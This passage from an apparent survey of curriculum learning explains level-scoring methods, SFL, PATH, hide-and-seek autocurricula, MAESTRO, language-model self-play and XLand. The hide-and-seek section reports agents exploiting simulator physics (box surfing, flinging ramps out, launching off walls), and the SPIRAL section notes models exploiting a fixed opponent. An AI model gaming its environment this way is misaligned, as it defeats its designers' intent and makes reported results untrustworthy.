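Both formulas use the value function's prediction where the definition of regret has the agent's actual return, so a wrong prediction makes the score wrong. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, with no bonus for speed. The agent has mastered one level, but the value function predicts only 0.6 there. The agent solves another level half the time, and the value function predicts 0.7. For simplicity, the prediction stays the same throughout each episode, and γ and λ are both 1.

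| | Mastered level | Half-solved level |
|---|---|---|
| Best return so far | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted return | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Actual average return | 1 | 0.5 |
| True regret | 0 | 0.5 |
| MaxMC | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| PVL | 0.4 | half of 0.3 = 0.15 |
| PLR's original score | 0.4 | average of 0.3 and 0.7 = 0.5 |
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.25 |

MaxMC and PVL both rank the mastered level first, so the agent spends its time on a level where it has nothing left to learn. With correct predictions, MaxMC would give 0 and 0.5, the true regrets. PLR's original score ranks the levels correctly here, but it would also stay high on a level where success depends on a coin toss.

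### Do the scores find useful levels?

Rutherford and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. They ran their best PLR agent, trained with MaxMC on the robot-navigation task, on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, divided equally into ten groups by the agent's success rate, from almost never solved to almost always solved. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared the scores with the success rates.

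MaxMC did not correlate with the learnability score p(1 − p), but rose slightly with the success rate p. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores were so scattered that many mastered levels ranked alongside the useful ones. The researchers suspect the value function is the cause, because it has trouble predicting returns when the robot sees little of the map.

The slight correlation in this test only weakly supports the paper's main finding, that these scores follow success rate and not regret. The stored levels are better evidence, because both methods mostly replayed levels that the agent could already solve. On average over training, agents solved the levels in PLR's stores about 85 per cent of the time and those in ACCEL's stores 94 to 97 per cent of the time. The average learnability was only 0.01 to 0.02, out of a possible 0.25.

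The problem is the estimates, not the idea of regret. In the robot task, reward comes mainly from reaching the goal, so 1 − p is close to the true regret on any solvable level. When Rutherford and colleagues selected by 1 − p among solvable levels only, the agent did as well as with their own method. Without that restriction it did poorly, because impossible levels have the highest 1 − p.

### Sampling For Learnability

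Sampling For Learnability (SFL) regularly tests the agent on large batches of random levels, directly measures its success rate p on each, and trains it on the levels with the highest p(1 − p).

Rutherford and colleagues justify the formula as a rough estimate of expected improvement. In it, p is how often the agent succeeds and so can learn from a success, and 1 − p is its room for improvement. Moving the peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better on the robot task, and moving it to 0.99 worked badly. Giving the same score to every level the agent sometimes but not always solves did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat PLR and ACCEL, so much of the gain comes from discarding the levels it always or never solves.

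To compare the methods, they designed a test of worst cases:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones.
2. Run the agent ten times on each level.
3. Find the α per cent of levels on which this agent did worst.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success rate, which they call the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The second run corrects for bad luck in the first. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of solving any level and attempts each of 10,000 levels ten times, it will fail all ten attempts on about ten levels by chance. On the first run it would seem unable to solve those levels, but on the second it would solve them about half the time.

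With α at 100 per cent, CVaR is the ordinary average, and by that measure all the methods scored about the same on the single-robot task. On the worst levels, SFL was clearly ahead in both the single-robot task and mazes. With four robots, SFL beat domain randomisation, but PLR and ACCEL didn't. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation on XLand-MiniGrid when it had the same computing time as PLR.

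CVaR measures how well an agent handles rare levels from a familiar generator, not new kinds of level. It requires a program that checks which levels are solvable.

SFL's formula needs a yes-or-no outcome, and the researchers tested it only in environments without chance events. For tasks with graded rewards, they suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts, but they did not test this. SFL also needs a fast simulator and a generator that produces useful levels reasonably often.

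### A score for levels that go wrong

Mead and colleagues proposed a different estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA). PVL is high when an attempt goes better than predicted, though we would expect hard levels to go worse. MNA adds the reward so far to the predicted reward to come at each point in an attempt, takes the highest total, and subtracts the total reward the agent received.

Suppose the value function predicts 0.3 at the start and 0.8 when the goal comes into view, but the agent takes a wrong turn and runs out of time. With γ and λ at 1, PVL is zero, because the result was worse than every prediction. MNA is 0.8 up to the point where the goal comes into view, because the agent apparently could have earned 0.8 and got nothing. The full formula averages over several lengths of look-ahead to reduce the effect of bad predictions. A level the agent has never solved scores zero,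 because an overoptimistic prediction could otherwise make an impossible level look valuable.

Mead and colleagues compared the scores in ordinary mazes, their locked-door mazes, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on hand-designed levels, averaged over eight training runs. The last row gives the results for their teacher that builds the level step by step as the agent explores it.

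| Method | Score | Mazes | Mazes with a locked door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| SFL | p(1 − p) | 88 | 68 | 2 |
| PLR | PVL | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| PLR | MNA | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL | PVL | 87 | 45 | 16 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91 | 90 | 21 |
| Step-by-step generation | MNA | 96 | 93 | 49 |

In the locked-door mazes, the choice of score mattered more than whether levels were replayed or edited. PLR with either of the older scores did worse than random levels. But in Sokoban ACCEL did far better with MaxMC than with MNA, so MNA is not the best score everywhere. Mead and colleagues suggest that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and the rest are often hard, so a score that favours difficult levels adds little. SFL's 2 per cent is consistent with this, since SFL draws its levels at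 random.

Agents trained on locked-door mazes of 17 by 17 squares did about equally well with step-by-step generation (78 per cent) and with PLR using MNA (77 per cent). When the training mazes were 21 by 21 squares, step-by-step generation reached 80 per cent and PLR only 43. The results of step-by-step generation also depend on the score used to train the teacher. When that score was PVL or MaxMC, agents did no better than with domain randomisation, and usually worse.

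### Following an order of difficulty

ACCEL's edits can make a level harder or easier, and ACCEL does not check that the agent has mastered a level before editing it. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) instead order levels explicitly, in a graph whose arrows lead from easier levels to harder ones, such as from a maze to the same maze with up to five more walls.

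The PATH method keeps many positions in the graph at once. When the agent's average return on a level passes a threshold, that position moves along a random arrow to a harder level. If the agent doesn't reach it after a set number of tries, PATH abandons the route and starts another from an easy level. After many routes have ended, PATH begins to favour levels with a high PVL and starts several new routes from each level the agent masters.

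In mazes, PATH solved 99.4 per cent of 1,000 random layouts, against 97.7 per cent for PLR, 97.6 for ACCEL and 95.0 for domain randomisation. The gap was larger on ten hand-made mazes, where PATH averaged 98 per cent and PLR and ACCEL about 80. PATH did all its maze training in the first stage, so these gains came from ordering the mazes by difficulty, not from estimating regret.

For the two-legged walker, Liu and Chen drew 1,000 random courses, most of which were too hard for any of the agents. PATH's walker crossed 11 per cent of them, ACCEL's 4, PLR's 2 and domain randomisation's 1. The second stage did help here, as performance with the first stage alone improved quickly and then levelled off.

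PATH requires someone to supply the order of difficulty, which is easy when a harder task has more walls or wider gaps but much more difficult for tasks such as cooking or conversation.

### When the agent stops being able to learn

A good selection of levels doesn't help an agent whose network has become hard to train. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* examined this in Kinetix, the physics testbed. Agents trained with PLR earned higher returns than those trained with domain randomisation, but their networks had larger gradients and their value functions were worse at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones. On the largest scenes, PLR kept giving high PVL scores to levels the agent rarely solved.

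The researchers then kept the rules for choosing levels the same but changed the agent, capping the size of the network's weights and having the value function predict a probability for each range of returns instead of a single number. With both changes, agents did better under PLR, ACCEL, SFL and domain randomisation for the same number of simulated steps. On the largest scenes, capping the weights gave most of the benefit by itself.

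The effect grew with longer training. When PLR ran on small scenes for five billion steps instead of two billion, the unmodified agent's return fell, while the modified agent kept improving. A designer who saw only the unmodified agent's results might conclude that the curriculum had run out of useful levels.

These experiments cover one testbed and one learning algorithm, and they don't prove that growing weights cause the decline. But they make earlier comparisons between curricula harder to interpret, because some of the differences may come from how much each agent deteriorated during long training. PVL and MaxMC also use the value function to score levels, so a degraded network makes the choice of levels worse.

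### When a curriculum beats random levels

An adaptive curriculum helps most when the generator rarely produces a level the agent can learn from. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested this most clearly by changing only how ATLAS paired instructions with levels. When they drew the two independently, 2.7 per cent of the pairs were solvable. Agents trained on random pairs (domain randomisation) solved almost nothing, while those trained with robust PLR or ACCEL did well. When they drew only instructions that mentioned objects present in the level, 83.4 per cent of the pairs were solvable. Domain randomisation then solved about 92 per cent of the hand-designed test problems, as many as the adaptive methods, whose results had risen by only one to three percentage points.

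Difficulty matters in the same way. When Rutherford and colleagues tested their maze agents on mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, domain randomisation did about as well as the other methods. On the robot task, SFL still did better than the others even with few obstacles, because steering around a single corner is already hard for a wheeled robot.

Domain randomisation can perform poorly even when a high share of the levels it draws are solvable. In the locked-door mazes it reached only 52 per cent, because the agent had seldom needed the key in training.

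The adaptive method also needs a score that identifies useful levels. PLR solved 3 per cent of those same mazes when it used PVL, so a bad curriculum can be much worse than no curriculum. A simple check before adopting a curriculum is to improve the random baseline, since Gilewicz and colleagues nearly doubled their robot's success rate just by limiting random training to easier terrain.

Many published comparisons, including those by Mead and colleagues and by Liu and Chen, also give every method the same number of learning updates. That ignores the time a method spends scoring levels or training a teacher. A simpler method could have used the extra time that step-by-step generation takes to train for longer or on more levels.

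## Letting agents set each other's tasks: hide-and-seek and other competitions

In a competitive game, the opponent can do the teacher's work, so nobody has to generate, score or store levels.

### How an opponent becomes a task

Leibo and colleagues point out that a player has to learn both which strategy to choose and how to carry it out as a sequence of basic actions. In hide-and-seek, a seeker whose strategy is to climb into a shelter has to find a ramp, drag it to the wall and run up it. Until hiders build shelters, this skill earns the seeker no extra reward, so the seeker has no incentive to learn it. After that, the skill can decide the game.

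Leibo and colleagues call such a change in the relative value of policies a challenge. They argue that the challenges of an autocurriculum also help with exploration. A lone learner usually has to try actions that look worse than its current best to find out whether they are better. A competitor meets new situations even if it always takes the action that looks best, because its opponent keeps learning to counter that action. This can push a learner off a local optimum like the one that kept the walker, trained on a fixed course, standing still at the edge of a gap.

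Leibo et al. (2019) propose autocurricula as a way around the "problem problem", the labour of building each new task by hand. But when they ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to avoid this work, they answer "perhaps not".

### The hide-and-seek arena

In the best-known test of the idea, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents can move, turn, grab a nearby object and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view.

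A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. At every later step, each hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and each seeker gets the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10. The reward doesn't depend on boxes, ramps or locks.

One neural network controls all the agents, but each acts on its own observations and memory. Baker and colleagues trained the network with PPO through self-play, in which the agents play against copies of themselves. During training only, the value function received the full state of the arena, including what was hidden from the agents. Without this information, and with the same amount of computing, the agents never got past the third of the strategies described below.

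### Six strategies

The agents went through six strategies, each a response to the one before.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes before it appeared | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Early in training | Hiders run away and seekers follow |
| Fort building | Hiders | About 25 million | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter |
| Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 million | Drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
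| Ramp defence | Hiders | About 110 million | Move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building |
| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million | Use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Later still | Lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing is possible because the simulation lets agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they are on the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore push itself along and take the box with it.

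OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't known the environment supported some of these strategies. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists other exploits from the company's announcement that fall outside the six stages. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and kept running away with it. Others abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards.

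In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered food in the arena, rewarded seekers for collecting it and penalised hiders for every piece lost. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

Reward alone would not have revealed these stages. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned surf defence, probably because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked.

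### What the progression required

The standard network had 1.6 million parameters. In the tests of scale, it needed 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion time steps) and 34 hours of training to reach ramp defence. The standard batch size was 64,000 short pieces of experience per update. With half that batch size, training was slower but needed only slightly more experience. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence within the allotted episodes.

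Random variation in the arena mattered too. Baker and colleagues removed it step by step, always with the same batch size:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
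| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

With random walls, one hider and one seeker still went through all six stages. Without walls, larger and varying teams got further than single players. In the two-stage runs with random starting positions, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. So even in this competition, part of the curriculum came from the random levels.

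The amount of experience needed also rose sharply when the researchers changed the minimum number of long boxes or gave each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team.

### Competition against curiosity

Researchers also try to get agents to explore without a set task by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations, an approach called intrinsic motivation. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with a simple form of this approach, in which the reward is 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has been in that state. The reward is 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth.

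The agent learned different behavior depending on which details defined a state. When only the boxes' positions on the floor counted, the agent moved around a lot and pushed boxes often. When the state also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, the boxes moved much less. A more advanced method, which rewards the agent when one network fails to predict another's output, did only slightly better on the full observations.

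Novelty search has the same difficulty, since someone has to decide which differences count. Baker and colleagues conclude that competition doesn't need this kind of supervision. But competition moves much of the designer's influence from the reward to the environment. In hide-and-seek, the researchers chose the ramps, the locks and the preparation phase, and some of those choices determined whether forts were worth building.

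### Do the skills carry over?

To test what the hide-and-seek agents had learned, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of object. They continued training the agents on each task and compared them with agents that had first trained on count-based exploration and agents that started from scratch. In the counting task, they froze the agents' network and trained only a small new part to output the answer.

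| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration agent |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
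| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as from scratch, but slower |

The last result is the most damaging, because the hiders had practised building shelters. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills are too entangled with the game for further training to reuse them easily, and that the gains came from better representations of what the agents see.

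They also tested agents taken from each of the six stages. Agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better on lock and return than agents from the first. On the construction tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as later ones. Counting was best in the first stage and then got worse.

### Cycling, forgetting and running out of moves

An agent can beat its latest opponent after every update without making any overall progress. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always learns the best answer to its previous version. It goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but after three updates the player is where it started. Leibo and colleagues note that versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and another program, Zen, also formed such a loop, in which beating one opponent did not guarantee beating a weaker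 one.

Forgetting can create the same problem in games without such a loop. If an agent loses its defence against an old strategy, that strategy works again and the competition repeats itself. Leibo and colleagues think humans avoid this because their culture keeps a long record of past solutions. Some forgetting is harmless, though. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences of Go moves and later dropped some of them for new variations.

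The usual remedy for cycling is to store old versions of the agent and keep playing against them. Fictitious self-play picks among all past versions with equal probability. In rock-paper-scissors, once the store holds equal numbers of all three strategies, no single reply beats the mixture, so the incentive to cycle disappears. However, many games are then against opponents that are far too weak. Prioritised fictitious self-play corrects this by choosing opponents according to how often the agent beats them. Suppose the agent beats three old versions 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. If each version is weighted by the agent's chance of failing to win against it, the agent plays them in 7, 36 and 57 per cent of its games.

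Neither method helps when the arena has no new strategies left to learn. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hide-and-seek has a limited number of strategies and that agents probably won't get past the six stages without changes to the environment. Wang and colleagues, who built POET, argue more broadly that competition in a fixed arena can't lead to general ability. Seekers and hiders will never need to cross a gap or read an instruction if the arena has none, however well they adapt to each other.

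### Changing the arena and the opponent together

One reply to this objection is to vary the level as well as the opponent. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, argue that a teacher has to choose the two together, because the hardest level against an attacker may be an open room, while the hardest against a defender may be a winding one. They illustrate this with a table of an agent's regret against three opponents on four levels.

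| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that separately picks the level and the opponent with the highest average regret chooses level 3 and opponent C, a pairing with a regret of 0.4. The highest regret in the table is 0.6, against opponent A on level 1.

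MAESTRO finds such pairs by combining robust PLR, where the agent learns only from replayed levels, with a store of old opponents. It works like this:

1. Save a frozen copy of the agent at intervals. Each copy becomes an opponent with its own store of levels.
2. Pick an opponent, usually the one whose store contains the level with the highest regret. Every other opponent keeps a small chance, so the agent doesn't forget how to beat it.
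3. Run robust PLR on that opponent's store of levels, with the agent playing against that opponent.

Freezing the opponents also keeps the scores meaningful, since a regret estimate soon goes out of date if the opponent is still learning.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a grid-based laser-tag game and a two-car racing game. They compared it with six combinations of existing methods, each of which chose levels and opponents independently. On 13 hand-designed laser-tag levels and 21 tracks based on Formula 1 circuits, none of which had appeared in training, MAESTRO's agents did best in matches against agents trained with the other methods. On average over four laser-tag levels and three tracks, they also beat specialists that had trained for the same number of updates on only the test level or track.

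In laser tag, MAESTRO's arenas at first grew larger and gained more walls. Once stronger opponents had joined the store, it favoured smaller arenas, where the players meet sooner and more often.

At equilibrium, the agent plays a best response to opponents that know the level in advance, on the levels with the highest regret. If both players can see everything, its policy is a Nash equilibrium on each of those levels. The proof covers only two-player zero-sum games, and Samvelyan and colleagues leave open when training reaches an equilibrium. Their results partly address the POET team's objection, because the agents coped with unfamiliar arenas and opponents. But the rules of each game stayed the same, so an agent trained to play laser tag in many rooms still hasn't learned to do anything else.

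### Language models that play games

Researchers can use language models to test whether competition improves abilities unrelated to the game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game against themselves. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and the only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

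One side often has an advantage, so the program subtracts the average for that game and seat from each player's result. If the first player averages 0.4, a win in that seat counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The imitation column shows the scores after training on 25,000 games played by a larger model.

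| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the last two, which had, gained 2 points or less. Perhaps the games mainly taught the first three to write out careful reasoning, which the others already did.

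Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against random moves made the models worse, and training against another language model stopped helping once the learner had found ways to exploit it. They contrast this with self-play, where the model kept winning 50 to 52 per cent of games against a slightly older version of itself. A model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games, so the better evidence for self-play is that it led to higher scores on the reasoning tests.

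In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's official code with the smallest Qwen model and got weaker results. The model's score on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 50 to 45 per cent after self-play, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent. The test has only 40 problems, so the drop amounts to two answers, and the rerun did show a large gain on another mathematics test.

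Feng and colleagues think a win-or-loss reward has trouble producing transferable reasoning because it rewards rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen" as much as general methods such as working out expected value, and because a game's rules stay fixed while a mathematics problem changes as you break it down. They therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning, giving more weight to games where it was abstract and a bonus where it deepened from turn to turn. This raised the AMC-23 score to 60 per cent. The improvement no longer comes from competition alone, since it depends on GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning.

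Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write 26 new games, which made 29 families together with SPIRAL's three. Smaller models first imitated a larger model's play, then trained by self-play. A control group instead imitated the same amount of text from the larger model solving logic, tracking and mathematics problems. The scores are averages over 13 reasoning tests.

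| Model | Before | Imitation: ordinary problems | Imitation: three games | Then self-play | Imitation: 29 families | Then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

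Most of the gain came from imitating the larger model. On three of the four models, ordinary problems worked about as well as the three games, and on the fourth, Mistral-Nemo, they worked much better than any game. Self-play then added between 0.2 and 2.8 points. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the game transcripts and kept only the moves, scores fell far below their starting level, so the gains depended on the written reasoning.

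These results suggest that competitive games can improve reasoning outside the game, but that competition accounts for only a small part of the gain once a model has learned from a stronger one. Li and colleagues compared self-play only with other self-play, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with known answers would have added more.

With the amount of training data held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the smallest Qwen model's average score from 59.1 to 63.5. The largest increase came between 4 and 8 families. With all 29 families, adding transcripts beyond about 1,000 brought almost no gain.

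## Training one agent across a vast space of tasks: XLand and AdA

MAESTRO varies the arena and the opponent but keeps the rules of the game fixed. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind simulator that also varies the rules, and the training of a single agent on millions of the resulting tasks.

### Worlds, games and co-players

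An XLand task combines a world, a game and the other players. The world is a three-dimensional landscape of floors at up to six heights, some joined by ramps. It contains movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. A player sees the world through a first-person camera and can move, pick things up and use one of two kinds of gadget. The first freezes an object in place for five seconds. The second removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started.

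Each player has a goal, written as a formula over simple statements that one thing is, or isn't, near, on, holding or seeing another. The formula joins statements with "and" to make options, and joins options with "or". For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent who isn't holding the yellow one. At each time step, the player gets a reward of 1 if its formula is true and 0 otherwise. A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so a player can earn at most 900. Hide-and-seek needs one statement per player, with the seeker rewarded for seeing the hider and the hider for not being seen.

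A player knows only its own goal, so it has to infer the others' goals from their behavior. The other players are agents with fixed policies, ranging from one that never moves to the best agents from earlier in the project.

Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9 by 9 grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ different landscapes. With about 200 basic statements and up to three options of three statements each, they count more than 10³⁷ two-player games, though many are very similar, such as the same game with purple swapped for yellow. Training used a tiny part of this space. According to DeepMind's summary *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, made from 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

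Random sampling produces few interesting tasks. To get worlds that are hard to navigate, the researchers trained an agent to reach one object while a program altered the worlds a little at a time. The program kept a world if the agent reached the object in at least 1 but fewer than 50 of 100 attempts, a criterion similar to Brant and Stanley's. Random formulas almost never make a fully competitive game, in which the players never get a reward at the same moment. The game generator therefore edits a formula repeatedly until the game is close to a chosen level of competitiveness.

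### Accepting a task

For each candidate task, the program runs the current agent ten times and a control policy, which acts at random, ten times. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so the task isn't too easy.
2. The agent usually beats the control policy by some margin, so the task isn't too hard.
3. The control policy's average score is low, so the reward doesn't come by luck.

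Suppose a task passes only if the agent scores at most 450 and beats the control by more than 2 in each of ten attempts, and the control averages less than 5. A task where the agent scores between 10 and 60 and the control scores 0 passes. If the agent scores 600 once, the program rejects the task as too easy. It also rejects a task where the agent always scores 0, even if a little practice would have been enough for the agent to start learning it.

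The right thresholds change as the agent improves, so Stooke and colleagues adjust them through population-based training. Several agents learn in parallel, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. At intervals, if one agent does at least as well as another on three summary scores and better overall, a copy of it replaces the weaker agent. The copy inherits the stronger agent's thresholds and current tasks, with random changes to some of the settings.

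This choice of tasks mattered more than any other part of the system that the researchers tested in later training. Removing it lowered the agents' score on their weaker tasks by about 65 per cent, while replacing population-based training with a fixed set of settings lowered it by about 20 per cent.

### Five generations

The researchers trained five populations one after another, and the best agent of each generation became the teacher of the next. For the first four billion steps, new agents learned partly by imitating the teacher's choices, a technique called distillation. The teacher also joined the pool of co-players, which became stronger as training went on.

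The first two generations were trained with a different reward, because an untrained agent seldom reaches a goal by chance. Under "self reward-play", an agent that achieves its goal must then undo it, then achieve it again, and gets a reward at each switch. This gives it a reason to keep changing things, whereas an ordinary agent that has reached its goal has a reason to stand still, since moving might lose the reward. The full method got some reward on 84 per cent of tasks after 16 billion steps. When Stooke and colleagues removed both self reward-play and task selection, the agents learned nothing useful.

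To test whether starting a new generation improved performance, the researchers also continued training the fourth. The fifth still performed better with the same amount of training.

### A network that can change its mind

If an agent's goal is "A or B", its best possible return can't be lower than for A alone, since it can always ignore B. The agent's neural network, the goal-attention network (GOAT), uses this fact by estimating the future reward for the whole goal and for each option separately. When an option's estimate is higher than the whole goal's, the network shifts to the internal state it would have if that option were its only goal.

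In one test, an agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. When it set off, it estimated that the floor was the better option. After about two and a half seconds the sphere came into view, the estimate for that option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead. Replacing GOAT with a simpler network lowered the score by about 30 per cent, in addition to the loss from removing population-based training.

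### Scoring without a common scale

The best possible reward might be 850 on one XLand task and 40 on another, so average reward would mostly reflect performance on the high-reward tasks. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide each score by an estimate of the best achievable score on that game. Because the true best is unknown, they use the score that the best mixture of their existing agents can guarantee against the least helpful co-players. The estimate rises when a new agent beats that mixture. For reported results, they kept the set of reference agents fixed.

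They then sort an agent's normalised scores from worst to best and take the percentiles up to the median. One agent counts as better than another only if its score is at least as high at each of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

Suppose an agent scores 1 on four tasks out of ten and 0 on the other six. Its average is 0.4, but it ranks below an agent that scores 0.3 on all ten because its median is 0. If the first agent instead scored 1 on six tasks and 0 on four, neither would rank above the other. The rule favours breadth, as the researchers intended, but leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

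The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different co-players. None of the games or worlds had appeared in training.

| Result on test tasks | Best agent after two generations | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks where the final agent never got a reward and found that a human couldn't have solved them either. Most required making another player hold an object or stand on a certain floor. But the standard of getting any reward is easy to meet, since a reward on one time step out of 900 is enough. The 112 per cent is also relative to the researchers' own earlier agents, so it doesn't mean that the agent beat humans or came close to perfect play.

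### Hand-written tasks

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agent averaged 585 points on them, at least 65 per cent of the maximum. As a hider, it ran up a ramp and stayed on the far side of a platform. Hide-and-seek wasn't entirely new to the agent, because in training it had often had the goal of seeing another player, though never one whose goal was to stay hidden.

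One task went further outside the training conditions by placing a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, which the world generator never allows. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another task, it reshuffled three cubes for most of a minute until they happened to satisfy the goal, then stopped. It had to recognise success from the camera image because its policy gets no information about reward.

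It is hard to tell how much of this is problem solving. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the throwing may be a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. DeepMind adds that such behaviours often look accidental, although they occur consistently. Moving objects around out of habit is still useful, and it would explain why the agent failed on tasks that needed several ramps in a row.

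Other failures came from things the training worlds never contained. When a chasm separated the agent from its target, the agent fell in and couldn't get out, because every place in the training worlds had an exit. It also failed to lead a co-player to a particular floor, even though the co-player was following it.

The researchers then gave the agent 100 million more steps, about 30 minutes, on individual hand-written tasks. They measured the results as a share of 900 points:

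| Agent | Share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 30 minutes | 9% |
| XLand agent, no further training | 39% |
| XLand agent after 30 minutes of further training | 77% |

Agents trained from scratch got no reward on most of these tasks. The XLand agent even learned to lead the follower to the right floor. The paper reports an average improvement of 340 per cent, while the table shows the score roughly doubling. The table is the better guide, because the larger number probably comes from averaging the gain on each task, and a very low starting score makes any gain look large in percentage terms.

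### Learning within a few attempts

Some tasks can't be solved on the first attempt except by luck, because the agent lacks information it can get only by trying things. DeepMind's next system, AdA (Adaptive Agent), addressed these tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdA and a new version of the simulator, XLand 2.0.

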